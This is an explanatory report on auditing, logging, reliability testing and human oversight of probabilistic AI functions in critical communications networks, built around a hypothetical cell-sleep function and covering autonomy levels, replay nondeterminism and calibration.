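# Auditing and human oversight of probabilistic AI in critical communications networks

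## Where does AI act in critical communications networks?

A critical communications network is one whose failure can endanger life or essential services. Examples include the mobile networks that carry emergency calls, the radio systems that police, fire and ambulance crews use, and the railway radio that links train drivers with signallers. Network operators, the companies and agencies that run these networks, have automated parts of the work for decades, mostly with fixed rules that engineers wrote and their colleagues could read. They now give a growing share of the work to probabilistic models, which learn statistical patterns from data and output a probability estimate or a result derived from one. An AI function is a component that uses such a model to make or support a network decision.

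Replacing rules with probabilistic models can make it harder to account for failures in the network. When a rule misfires, an investigator can usually find the line responsible. But if a model gives a 96% chance of a quiet night and the night turns out busy, there may be no faulty line to find, and the estimate may still have been reasonable. Audits and human oversight are the usual response. Their effectiveness depends on where in the network the model sits, how fast it acts and how much authority the operator has given it.

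### The network and its critical services

A phone connects by radio to the nearest base station. Each base station serves one or more cells, which are areas with their own signal, and the base stations together form the radio access network, or RAN. Fibre and microwave links, known as transport, carry traffic from the RAN to the core, a set of software functions that check who the subscriber is, keep track of where the phone is and connect the call. Management systems collect alarms and measurements from all these parts and send them new configurations.

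The effect of a fault depends on which part of the network it occurs in. A dead cell leaves one neighbourhood with poor coverage or none, while a fault in the core can cut off every subscriber the core serves, even if all the base stations are still transmitting. *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (Ameur, Mekrache and colleagues, 2026), a survey, identifies opportunities to use AI in every part. In transport, an AI agent can ask the routing controller to move traffic ahead of a predicted peak. The 5G core has a standard analytics function that forecasts how users will move and flags abnormal traffic. In the RAN, outside software can adjust how cells share radio capacity and when a phone passes from one cell to the next.

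Most of this equipment is ordinary. A base station that carries films is critical because it also carries emergency calls. Railway radio on some lines also carries the data that authorises a train to proceed, so losing it stops the trains. For first responders, a network can be switched on and still not provide a usable voice service. *Mission Critical Voice Roundtable Report* (Kahn and Soucy, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes four measures of that service: the time from pressing the talk button until the listener hears intelligible speech, the delay once the channel is open, the clarity of the voice, and the probability that a message arrives and the listener understands it.

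The industry usually uses a cruder measure, availability, which is the share of time that a service works. The traditional target for telecoms equipment is "five nines", or 99.999%, which allows about 5.3 minutes of downtime a year; four nines allows about 53. The figure is an average, so it can hide long outages. A network of 10,000 cells that averages five nines may still accumulate 876 hours of cell downtime in a year, and those hours could all fall on a single cell, which would then be out of service for five weeks.

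### How fast the loops run

How fast a part of the network must respond largely determines which kind of AI suits it. Open RAN, an approach in which network operators combine radio equipment and software from different suppliers through published interfaces, specifies these timescales.

Control loops faster than 10 milliseconds run inside the base station. Its scheduler decides about every millisecond which phone may use which piece of spectrum, so any model in that loop has to be small and fast. Applications called xApps run on a nearby controller in loops of 10 milliseconds to 1 second and handle tasks such as handovers between cells. Applications called rApps run in the management layer in loops slower than 1 second and set policies for the faster loops. All of these loops can be closed, meaning that software measures the network, decides what to do and acts without waiting for a person.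 The loops in the first two bands are too fast for a person to approve individual actions.

Forecasting models estimate how much traffic a cell will carry over the next 15 minutes or the next week, and mostly feed the slow loops. Anomaly detectors learn what normal measurements look like and flag departures from them. They work across the core and the management systems and raise alarms, which may be followed by an automatic repair. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that have brought higher rewards. This suits xApps, where the reward arrives quickly and engineers can limit the range of permitted actions. Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah (2026) judge in *6G Needs Agents* that most AI in today's wireless systems is narrow in this way, with models that forecast traffic or steer radio beams and reinforcement learning confined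 to bounded loops.

A language-model agent uses a large language model to plan a task in steps and calls software tools to carry them out, so it suits tasks that allow well over 1 second. Ameur and colleagues divide automatic repair into detecting an anomaly, finding its root cause and choosing a remedy. Ordinary time-series models can handle detection, but choosing a remedy takes planning. Ameur and colleagues attribute the recent interest in agents to this last stage, where an agent might diagnose a fault and propose a configuration change. Ferrag and colleagues propose that agents reason in a layer above deterministic network equipment, which always gives the same output for the same input, with a policy check before anything executes. None of the language models they tested on a telecoms benchmark met the requirements for speed, throughput and accuracy together. Their design is a proposal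 supported by a proof of concept and does not describe live networks.

Emergency control rooms also use AI, for example to transcribe or translate calls, but these tools work on calls the network has already delivered.

### The cell-sleep function

In a hypothetical example with illustrative numbers, a network operator has 10,000 cells and wants to save energy by powering down the quiet ones. Every 15 minutes, its cell-sleep function, which would run as an rApp, makes a batch of 10,000 decisions, one per cell. That is 96 decisions per cell per day, or 960,000 across the network. For each decision, a model uses recent traffic, the hour, the weekday and the load on neighbouring cells to estimate the probability that the cell's traffic will stay low for the next 15 minutes. The cell sleeps if the estimate is 0.95 or more and stays on otherwise.

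If the model's probabilities are well calibrated, traffic will rise anyway in one of every twenty decisions made at exactly the 0.95 threshold, and less often above it. Usually nobody is harmed, because neighbouring cells pick up the phones and the sleeping cell wakes, though some downloads slow. But an emergency call may fail if the sleeping cell was the only one with a strong enough signal to reach a caller in a basement or valley, or if the neighbouring cells are full because a motorway crash has set dozens of people phoning at once. In many countries a phone can place an emergency call through any compatible network in range, but this only helps where a competitor covers the same area.

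In a worse case, the model makes no error and an emergency caller still gets no signal. The model estimates the probability of low traffic, and a single emergency call from an empty road at three in the morning hardly counts as traffic, so the forecast can be right even when someone needs the cell. A network operator that treats a high probability of low traffic as a high probability that nobody will need the cell has made a safety decision, perhaps without noticing.

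The model can also drift, which means its estimates become less accurate than they were in testing because the network traffic has changed. A new housing estate or a changed bus timetable can cause drift with no change to the model's code. Stephen Douglas of the test company Spirent told RCR Wireless that network operators were setting up dashboards to detect drift, and that analytics staff who had expected AI to replace them were now monitoring the models.

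### Who decides: the autonomy levels

The common scale for how much of a job a network operator has handed over to the system comes from TM Forum, an industry association of network operators and their suppliers. The scale does not measure how fast the loop runs. TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) splits an operational job into five activities and assigns each to people, the system or both.

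| Level | Carrying out | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Setting the intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | people | people | people | people | people |
| 1, assisted | both | both | people | people | people |
| 2, partial | system | both | both | people | people |
| 3, conditional | system | system | both | both | people |
| 4, high | system | system | system | system | both |
| 5, full | system | system | system | system | system |

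In this vocabulary, an intent is a goal without a method, such as "cut energy use by a tenth and keep coverage". The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most for oversight, because at Level 4 the system makes the decision. At Level 3, the cell-sleep function might draw up a list of cells and wait for someone to approve it, which keeps a human in the loop. At Level 4, the function acts while a person watches and can intervene, an arrangement called human on the loop. Under TM Forum's target for fault management at Level 4, the system handles at least 90% of the defined sub-scenarios automatically, but some repairs still need manual review.

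Levels 1 to 4 of the network autonomy scale apply only to selected scenarios, while Level 5 covers all of them, a qualification that network operators' announcements tend to omit. A scenario is one kind of work in one part of the network, such as fault management in the radio access network (RAN). Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) describes how NBN Co, an Australian network operator, earned a Level 4 validation in June 2026 for handling a single problem, weather that bends radio signals and degrades its fixed wireless service. An AI agent predicts the degradation, isolates the cause and applies a fix, with automatic rollback and no human intervention "in the standard operational flow". People handle anything outside that flow. The research firm TeckNexus, which tracks 50 network operators, found none that had removed the human reviewer from exceptions.

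### What is in service in 2026

By June 2026 TM Forum had awarded 40 such validations to 17 network operators, according to Telecoms Tech News. Whole networks lag far behind. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* reports a TM Forum survey of 125 people at 80 companies, in which 21% put their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. TM Forum places most network operators between Levels 2 and 3, but an Accenture study cited in the same article puts 79% at Level 0 or 1. Differing samples are unlikely to fully explain this conflict. TM Forum itself found its assessment tool too subjective and too high-level. The safest reading is that Level 4 exists in a modest number of narrow jobs and that nobody has a dependable figure for the rest.

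The cell-sleep function would sit at the automated end. Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks*, which draws on self-assessments by 45 companies, gives energy-efficiency optimisation an average score of 3.9, among the highest of any use case. Changes to network configuration average 1.9, the lowest. This gap seems odd given the claim in TM Forum's *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN* that human error during such changes causes the overwhelming majority of outages. Bain attributes the low score to old support systems and the number of vendors and network domains that a single change can affect.

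Some AI deployments act on live networks at scale. In January 2026, a winter storm cut power to more than a million customers in the United States. T-Mobile used its automation to make around 30,000 antenna adjustments to keep people connected during the storm, its technology chief John Saw said at an industry congress covered by Fierce Network. Telefónica had 12 Level 4 use cases in full operation at the end of 2025, by its own count in Computer Weekly's *Telefónica accelerates its transformation to autonomous networks* (2026), but it does not expect its group-wide average to reach 3.75 until 2028. TM Forum's *From ideas to impact* (2026) reports that a system of cooperating agents at the Indonesian operator Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison processes 126,000 anomalies a month and resolves over 80% of faults on its own, with diagnostic accuracy above 90%. These figures warrant some caution because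 they come from an award announcement. At that volume, 90% accuracy would mean 12,600 wrong diagnoses a month.

Other results cited alongside these come from trials. Telkomsel, also in Indonesia, reported that predictive operations reduced lost wireless traffic by 12.6% in a trial in the east of the country. In October 2026, about 40 teams of developers built controls for network agents at a TM Forum hackathon, working only in a simulated network.

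TM Forum found that almost a third of its respondents had introduced generative AI into network operations and that most were still planning to. Much of the AI in use advises but does not act. Robert Curran of Appledore Research, speaking to RCR Wireless, distinguished copilots, which suggest causes and next steps while a person stays in charge, from agents, which carry out diagnosis and recovery themselves. TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing* (2026) describes an industry whose agents still work mostly as copilots. They analyse data, identify faults and recommend actions, and independent action is the longer-term aim. NBN Co and Indosat are further along than this.

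### Audit, explanation, oversight and assurance

Suppose the cell-sleep function switches off a hillside cell at 02:15, and at 02:20 a driver on the road below cannot reach the emergency services. Four kinds of work are relevant to what happened, and people in the field often fail to distinguish them.

Human oversight means that a person, the supervisor, reviews, approves, overrides or stops an AI function's actions before or during an event. Here, it would have meant a supervisor refusing to let that cell sleep, or waking it in time. Engineers can add a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks decisions during operation and can block them, and a fallback, simpler logic that takes over when a decision is blocked. Neither counts as human oversight, because neither is a person.

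Either the model or a separate method can produce an explanation of why the model gave its output. It might point to the hour and to three weeks of empty nights. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecoms, asks for more in its non-binding *Concepts and Principles of Trust for Autonomous Networks including IMT-2020 and Beyond* (2025). There, explainability covers both the general procedure and the specific decision, in terms that people with varying expertise, including the public, can follow. The ITU also wants the autonomous network and its suppliers to "take responsibility" for decisions. It is hard to see what that could mean for the network, since responsibility has to rest with a company or a person.

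Assurance requires the network operator to argue before the event, with evidence, that the function is acceptably safe for a stated use. The written argument is called an assurance case. Operators need this evidence even when they are confident in their AI. In a survey of 130 network operators with IBM, TM Forum (2026) found that 72% believed their AI was trustworthy, but only 14% could produce evidence that it was.

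In an audit, someone other than the builder examines evidence of whether the system did what it was required to do. The hillside system could well pass, because the estimate was above 0.95, traffic was low and the cell slept as specified. The fault would then lie in the requirement. To reach that finding, an auditor needs to know which model version ran, on what inputs, with what output and under whose permission. Guy Lupo, who leads TM Forum's work on trustworthy AI, told TelecomTV that logs may not be enough for this, because a network operator has to be able to reconstruct a decision, not just know that an event took place. The obvious way to try is a replay, in which the recorded decision is run again to see whether the same inputs give the same output.

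## Why is a probabilistic decision hard to reconstruct afterwards?

Suppose an auditor replays the hillside decision using the network operator's database. The log for 02:15 has an estimate of 0.962, which was enough to let the cell sleep. The replay returns 0.71, which would have kept the cell on. The engineers may answer that the model is probabilistic, as though that accounted for the gap. (All numbers for the cell-sleep function remain illustrative.)

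Calling a system "probabilistic" explains very little about why its decisions are hard to reconstruct, because people use the word for at least five different things, some of which involve no randomness.

### What people mean by "probabilistic"

The cell-sleep model outputs a probability, which does not by itself make a decision hard to replay. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) describes a trained classifier as a function that returns p(y|x), the probability of outcome y given input x. Training tunes the function's parameters, which engineers then freeze before deploying the model. The vast majority of deployed systems learn nothing further. A frozen function that receives the same x should return the same number each time. The 0.962 represents uncertainty about traffic on the hill, but the computation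 that produces it is not random.

Other systems use randomness by design. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one, and the software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token. Reinforcement learning programs also sometimes try random actions, in case one works better. Computers generate these draws from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence. A network operator that stores the seed can repeat the draw, provided the probabilities come out the same.

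Even at temperature zero, a language model can give different texts for the same prompt because of small differences in the arithmetic between runs.

A replay can also fail because the model has changed. The network operator may have retrained it to counter drift, or a supplier may have replaced it with a new version without renaming the interface. The auditor is then examining the wrong model, and nobody may notice if the log has no version number.

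Opacity is a separate problem, because an auditor may be unable to explain a decision even when every replay reproduces it. Suppose the cell-sleep model is a small neural network with 24 inputs, two layers of 64 units and one output, which gives it 5,825 parameters. An auditor who had them all could work through the 5,696 multiplications by hand and arrive at 0.962. Computers repeat such work reliably. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a test in which a graphics processor ran the same matrix multiplication, the main operation in a neural network, 1,000 times and gave results that matched to the last bit. Yet no single parameter stands for "quiet rural night", and an auditor who had all 5,825 still could not tell from them why the answer was 0.962. Conversely, a rule that sends one cell in a hundred for inspection at random is easy to read,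 even though nobody can predict which cells it will pick.

### How a language model varies at temperature zero

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, and round the result of each step. With three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250. Rounding makes the order of addition matter. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding drops the 0.1, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, shuffled and added them 10,000 times, and got 102 different totals, all close to zero.

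A language model adds up long lists of products at every layer, so it is exposed to the same effect. In the operations that produce its text, the order of addition normally depends on how many requests the server is handling at the time. Thinking Machines Lab thinks this is the main cause. The usual explanation is that the graphics processor's parallel cores may finish in any order, but the order of addition in these operations does not normally depend on which core finishes first.

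Servers process requests from different users together in batches. With a large batch, each core can do all the additions for one request. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum across several cores and then combines the partial sums. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. How a server splits a long prompt can have the same effect on attention, the step in which the model weighs earlier tokens. The sender cannot control any of this or know who else was using the server.

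Most of these differences have no visible effect, because the same token remains the most probable. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a change in the last digits can reverse their order. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the text may diverge.

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 distinct texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City". The lab then replaced the operations with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts matched.

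The fix slows the model down. A smaller model took 42 seconds to process 1,000 requests with the fix and 26 without it, though the team had not put much effort into optimising it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also identifies varying batch sizes as the largest source of the problem, and describes building the fix into SGLang, a system for serving language models. This makes replay practical for a network operator that runs its own model, but an operator that rents one through a supplier's interface depends on the supplier to apply the fix. Even with the fix, a different graphics processor or software version can change the result, so an auditor two years later may need the original machine as well as the model.

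The 80 texts came from one prompt and one model, and they are not an error rate. The first 100 tokens were the same in every run. But an agent that diagnoses a fault may write far more than 100 tokens, and two runs could then name different cells to restart.

The same arithmetic can affect the cell-sleep function's estimates if it runs as a neural network on such hardware. The function made the original decision in a batch of 10,000, but an auditor who replays only that decision runs a batch of one, so the last digits of the estimate may differ. This matters only if the estimate is very close to 0.95. Rounding cannot plausibly turn 0.962 into 0.71, and the function does no sampling, so an auditor who sees that change should look for a changed model or changed inputs.

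### Must the record fix the outcome?

*Why Probabilistic Artificial Intelligence Cannot Be Audit Grade*, an unreviewed paper on the research repository Zenodo, argues that a court, regulator or auditor may need to reproduce a single decision, verify how the system made it, and challenge it using only the information that existed at the time. According to the paper, this requires "record-determinism", meaning that the preserved record must allow only one outcome. Formally, for any record r there must be one outcome y for which P(Y = y | R = r) = 1, where R is the record and Y the outcome. If the same record could have led to either "sleep" or "stay on", nobody can verify from the record why the cell slept. A system therefore fails an audit based on replay if its complete record leaves the outcome uncertain.

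The argument is sound but narrower than its title suggests. According to the abstract, even a probabilistic technique can pass if the record captures every source of randomness. An operator can do this by recording the input, the exact model and the seed. For a language model, the operator also needs software that fixes the order in which numbers are added. The argument therefore amounts to a requirement for good records, which a badly logged system of fixed rules would also fail.

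Storing the output is also an easy way to satisfy the definition. A log line reading "02:15, cell off" records the outcome completely and, if nobody has tampered with it, is good evidence of what the function did. But the auditor can't use it to check that the approved model produced that output from the function's inputs. A replay allows that check, and can expose an edited log or an unapproved model. Network operators should store the output even where they expect replay to work, because otherwise a failed replay would leave them with no evidence of what the function did.

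Not every audit needs a replay. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as the capacity of a system to be independently evaluated against standards set in advance, whether or not it is inherently transparent. This includes "reviewability", which relies on documentation and on logs that show the context in which people used the system. Investigators already review human decisions this way. An inquiry can establish what a railway signaller knew and which rule applied, even though nobody can rerun the shift. The Zenodo paper partly allows for this, since it separates replay from the statistical audits common in science and finance.

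The more serious limit is that even a perfect replay shows only what the function computed, not whether the decision was right. If a programming error makes the cell-sleep function ignore the load on neighbouring cells, every replay will ignore it too. To judge the decision, the auditor also needs to know what the function was required to do and what state the network was in afterwards. Establishing whether an estimate of 0.962 can be trusted requires testing over many decisions.

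Many audits will fail before auditors reach any of these questions, because the records are inadequate. Verma and colleagues list incomplete documentation and poor logging among the main organisational obstacles, and report that AI developers often regard documentation as slow and optional.

### What a sufficient record contains

For the cell-sleep function, a sufficient record of the 02:15 decision might look like this.

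| Item | Entry for the hillside cell | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Input snapshot | All 24 values the model received, each with the time of measurement | What information the function had |
| Model and data version | Model 4.2 with a fingerprint of its file; training data to 31 August; software and hardware versions | Which model to replay, and on what |
| Output and threshold | 0.962 against 0.95 | Why the estimate led to sleep |
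| Seed | None, because the function does not sample | Whether a random draw played a part |
| Tool calls | Sleep command to the cell, and the reply | What the function asked the network to do |
| Approvals | Standing permission from the head of radio operations; no approval of this decision | Who authorised it |
| Resulting network state | Cell off at 02:15:20; load and signal of the neighbouring cells | What the command did |

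The fingerprint is a short code computed from the model file. It changes if anyone alters the file, so it reveals a changed model even if the supplier forgets to update the version number.

The input snapshot has to hold the values themselves. A pointer to the database takes less storage, but the values in the database can change before an audit. In this version of the example, the feed of traffic counts from the hillside stalled at 01:30, and the collecting software kept supplying the last count, two active phones, without marking it as old. By 02:15 the police had closed the motorway and sent its traffic over the hill, and 14 phones were active. The model received a count of two and returned 0.962. At 02:40 the missing counts arrived and overwrote the old values in the database, so the auditor's replay used 14 and returned 0.71.

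With the snapshot, the replay gives 0.962, which explains the decision, but the auditor could still miss the real fault. The right model received the recorded input, and its estimate cleared the threshold. Only the measurement time shows that the traffic count was 45 minutes old. If the record lacked that column, the replay would give the same result and the auditor would find no fault. The auditor should conclude that the model computed correctly from stale telemetry, and that nobody had built in a check on its age.

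Storage is a weak reason not to keep such records in this case. At 2 kilobytes each, 960,000 decisions a day come to about 1.9 gigabytes, or 700 gigabytes a year, which fits on a single ordinary disk. Storage is a bigger obstacle in the fast loops. A model that made one scheduling decision per millisecond in each of 10,000 cells would produce 864 billion decisions a day, or about 1.7 petabytes of records at the same size. An operator would have to log a sample, or keep a short rolling buffer and save it when something goes wrong. Either way, someone has to choose in advance which decisions can be reconstructed.

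### Who caused it, when systems act on each other

Even a complete record of one decision may not show who or what caused the failed call, because in a closed loop the function's own actions change the data it later receives. A sleeping cell carries no traffic. If the operator feeds those zeros back into training without marking them, the next version of the model will learn that the hillside has no demand at two in the morning, partly because earlier versions switched the cell off. A decision in October may then result from hundreds of decisions made over the summer, which no single log entry will contain.

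Loops also interfere with each other. Suppose the cell-sleep function switches off the hillside cell at 02:15 because its neighbour has room for the phones. At 02:18 a separate load-balancing function, from another supplier, moves phones from a crowded cell into that same neighbour and fills it. At 02:20 the driver's call fails because one cell is off and the other is full. Both functions met their specifications, but the call would have gone through if either had not acted, so each supplier can truthfully cite the other's action as a cause. Replaying the models does not settle this, because it reproduces their outputs but not the state of the network. An auditor would need a simulation to estimate what would have happened otherwise, and the suppliers could dispute that estimate too.

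Chains of agents make this harder because much of the decision passes between them as text. Ferrag and colleagues describe draft proposals at the IETF, the internet standards body, in which an orchestrating agent splits a broad intent into subtasks for specialised agents in the core and the RAN. Given the earlier intent to cut energy use by a tenth and keep coverage, the orchestrating agent might pass on only "reduce active cells in quiet areas", losing the coverage condition. The radio agent carries out this instruction correctly, and a policy check allows the action because the agent is permitted to switch off cells. Each agent's own log looks reasonable, so the mistake shows up only if someone kept the exact messages between them, under an identifier that follows the intent from start to finish. The drafts call for standard communication between agents and for rules on agent identity,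 which suggests that network operators cannot yet rely on having either.

Long chains are also more likely to contain a mistake that someone has to trace. Stadelmann and colleagues give the example of an inspection system that is right on 95% of images. If it needs 30 images to check one item, it has a 78.5% chance of at least one error per item. By the same calculation, ten agent steps that are each 95% reliable have a 40% chance of at least one mistake. Both figures assume that errors are independent, which may not be true in a chain, since a later agent can correct an earlier mistake or build on it.

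Replaying an agent with live tools would reconfigure the live network, so the auditor has to supply the replies that the tools gave at the time. If the replayed agent makes a call that the original did not make, the replay stops because there is no recorded reply.

### What the 3GPP specification records

3GPP, the partnership of standards bodies that specifies mobile networks, has a specification for managing AI functions, TS 28.105, published in Europe as ETSI's *5G; Management and orchestration; Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) management* (2025). It covers AI for energy saving in the RAN, which is close to what the cell-sleep function does.

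The specification provides for much of the record. Every model must have an identifier and a version number. Each output must have an identifier, a type, a time and a result, and each report on a model's outputs must refer to the model that produced them. The management system must also be able to show an authorised user which actions followed from an output. This is useful because the function that receives an output does not always act on it, either for lack of confidence or to avoid a conflict with another action. The specification recommends, but does not require, a register of models with their versions, dates and deployment environments, whose stated purposes include reproducibility. It also recommends an inference history, which contains past outputs and the context in which the model produced them.

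The specification does not require enough context for an auditor. Its text describes context as network conditions, traffic, time of day and even weather, but its data format refers only to the entities that supplied the data and the entities that use the model, and has no field for the values themselves. None of the mandatory output fields holds the input snapshot, the threshold, the seed or the name of an approver. A supplier could add some of these to the result, which accepts any list of named values, but the specification does not require this. A report on the hillside decision could therefore meet the specification without showing that the traffic count was 45 minutes old.

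ETSI also allows version changes that the network operator does not see. The system that provides the AI function may load a new model without a specific request, within a policy that its user can set. When the user does request an update, it may not learn how the provider carried it out internally. The provider must delete the update request once the update finishes, and the update report is deleted with it. Notifications of such changes are optional. An auditor who wants to know which model was running on a given night, and why it replaced the previous one, may therefore depend on the network operator having saved its own copy of these records in time.

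A newer version of the data format does not change this. *Replace TS28105_AiMlNrm.yaml with the latest version in R19* (ruiyue, 2026), a contribution to 3GPP's code repository, updates the format from version 19.4.0 to 19.5.0. The edits concern model training and leave the reports on model outputs unchanged.

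## How much testing would show that a model is reliable enough?

A good record lets an auditor check a single decision, but it cannot tell the network operator how often the cell-sleep function will go wrong next year. To estimate that, the operator has to run the function many times and count the failures, and it first has to decide what a failure is. A wrong traffic forecast does not qualify, since the operator expects up to one in twenty of those at the threshold. Suppose that a failure means a decision to sleep that leaves someone unable to reach the emergency services. (The function's numbers remain illustrative.)

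### The rule of three

If the function makes n decisions, each with the same independent probability p of failing, the probability that none fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. When no failures are observed, statisticians conventionally rule out any value of p for which this probability is below 5%. The largest value left satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so this limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

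The result, 3/n, is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. A function with a higher failure rate would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of completing the test without a failure. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/n.

To show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, the cell-sleep function must make about 300,000 decisions without a failure. It makes 10,000 every 15 minutes, so a test that starts at 10 p.m. ends at 5:30 a.m. If one decision fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the function must make about 474,000 decisions in total.

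At 960,000 decisions a day, an error rate of 1 in 100,000 would block nearly ten emergency callers daily. To show that the function blocks fewer than one caller a year, the operator would need about a billion decisions without a blocked caller, or three years of operation. The same factor of three applies to any period, so showing less than one failure a decade would take thirty years without a failure.

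All this assumes that the operator notices every failure. An emergency call that never reaches the network may leave no entry in its logs. If investigators hear of only one such call in ten, the bound on the true rate is 30/n instead of 3/n.

### Decisions that fail together

A worse problem with the 7.5-hour test is that its decisions are not independent. The 10,000 decisions in a batch share the same weather, software and data feeds. A bug that affects one cell at 02:15 probably affects hundreds.

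Survey statisticians face the same difficulty when they interview whole households, because people who live together tend to give similar answers. They correct for it with the design effect. If n decisions come in batches of m, and the outcomes of two decisions in the same batch have correlation ρ, the effective number of independent decisions is n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ). For a full day of the cell-sleep function, n is 960,000 and m is 10,000.

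| Correlation ρ | Effective decisions in a day | Upper bound after a clean day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 960,000 | 1 in 320,000 |
| 0.01 | about 9,500 | 1 in 3,200 |
| 0.1 | about 960 | 1 in 320 |
| 1 | 96 | 1 in 32 |

A correlation of only 0.01 reduces the effective number of decisions by 99%. Adding cells barely helps, because a batch of any size counts for at most 1/ρ independent decisions, which is 100 here. The operator now has to test for about 32 days to collect 300,000 effective decisions.

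Even 32 days is optimistic, because the calculation treats each quarter of an hour as independent of the next, and storms and software faults last longer than that. If each batch is a whole day, with the same correlation of 0.01, a day of testing provides as much evidence as about 100 independent decisions, and the test takes more than eight years. A test with no failures can't show which figure is right, because estimating how strongly failures cluster requires some failures.

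The formula also doesn't account for conditions that never occurred during the test. Suppose a serious flood hits the region once every five years on average. A 32-day test has less than a 2% chance of including one, and the operator would have to test for 15 years to have a 95% chance. Yet a sleeping cell does the most harm during a flood, when neighbouring cells lose power and callers crowd onto the remaining ones. The operator should replay traffic from past disasters through the model or inject faults in a simulator, though the results are only as reliable as the simulation.

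### What testing cannot show

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot show that flight-critical software fails as rarely as it must. A common target is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that software meets this target takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 342,000 years on one computer or 342 years on a thousand.

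Running several versions of a program, written by separate teams, does not avoid the problem. If three versions each fail once in a thousand hours, multiplying their failure rates gives a joint failure rate of once in a billion hours. The multiplication is valid only if the versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli pointed out that demonstrating independence takes as much testing as demonstrating the original target.

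Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They calculated that a rational observer who knows only that a program has run for t hours without failing should put its chance of surviving another s hours at t/(t + s). After one year without failure, the program has a 1 in 2 chance of surviving another year and a 1 in 11 chance of surviving another ten.

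Few communications services need a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, and industrial standards grade less extreme targets as safety integrity levels. But retraining adds a difficulty that Butler and Finelli's flight software mostly did not have. Each retrained model is a new program, so a network operator that retrains every month never finishes a three-year test. Some of the old evidence presumably still applies, since the new model resembles the last one, but no formula gives the amount.

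### Calibration

Counting rare disasters makes poor use of the data, because almost no decision leads to one. The operator can check much sooner whether the model's probabilities are accurate. A model is calibrated if traffic stays low in 95% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.95, in 80% of those to which it gives 0.80, and so on. To check this, the operator groups past decisions by the model's estimate and counts how often traffic stayed low in each group. The counts for 100,000 past decisions follow.

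| Average estimate in the group | Decisions | Busy periods expected | Busy periods observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 10,000 | 3,000 | 2,950 |
| 0.90 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 2,100 |
| 0.96 | 40,000 | 1,600 | 1,640 |
| 0.99 | 30,000 | 300 | 900 |

A common summary is the average gap between each group's expected and observed rates, weighted by group size. For this table it is 0.8 percentage points. An operator that saw only this low average would miss the error in the last row, where the model is most confident and traffic rose three times as often as predicted.

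Suppose the engineers fix this and the model becomes perfectly calibrated. Even with an estimate of 0.95 that traffic in the hillside cell will stay low at 02:15, traffic could still rise, so one night's outcome cannot show whether the estimate was right. That takes a group of decisions, and the result depends on which decisions are grouped together. For example, take 1,000 decisions with an estimate of 0.95, of which 900 concern town cells and 100 concern rural ones. If traffic stays low in 873 of the town cases and 77 of the rural ones, the total is 950 and the model is perfectly calibrated overall. Yet it is wrong in 23% of the rural cases, where the neighbouring cells are furthest away.

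A model can also be calibrated without being useful. If 80% of all periods are quiet, a model that always outputs a 0.80 probability of quiet is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish quiet cells from busy ones.

A sleeping cell carries no traffic, so the operator cannot measure what it would have carried, and the outcomes are missing for the decisions that matter. One remedy is to leave on a random 1% of the cells that the function selects to switch off. If the function makes 400,000 sleep decisions a day, this yields 4,000 measured outcomes a day and uses a little extra energy. The operator then learns about calibration a hundred times more slowly than the number of decisions suggests.

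### Conformal prediction

An operator checks calibration after the fact. Conformal prediction instead puts a margin around each forecast, with a guarantee about how often the margin will be wide enough to contain the true value. It works with any model, however opaque.

Suppose a model forecasts the number of active phones in a cell. The operator takes 999 past cases that the model was not trained on, subtracts the forecast from the true number in each, and sorts the errors from lowest to highest. If the 990th error is 6 phones, the operator adds 6 to every later forecast to get an upper limit. When the model forecasts 2 phones on the hillside, the upper limit is 8, and the operator may put the cell to sleep only if neighbouring cells have room for 8 phones.

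If the new case is of the same kind as the 999 old ones, the true number will be at or below the limit at least 99% of the time. The new case's error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 99% chance of landing in the first 990. This holds regardless of how the model works or how good it is, though a poor model gets a wide margin.

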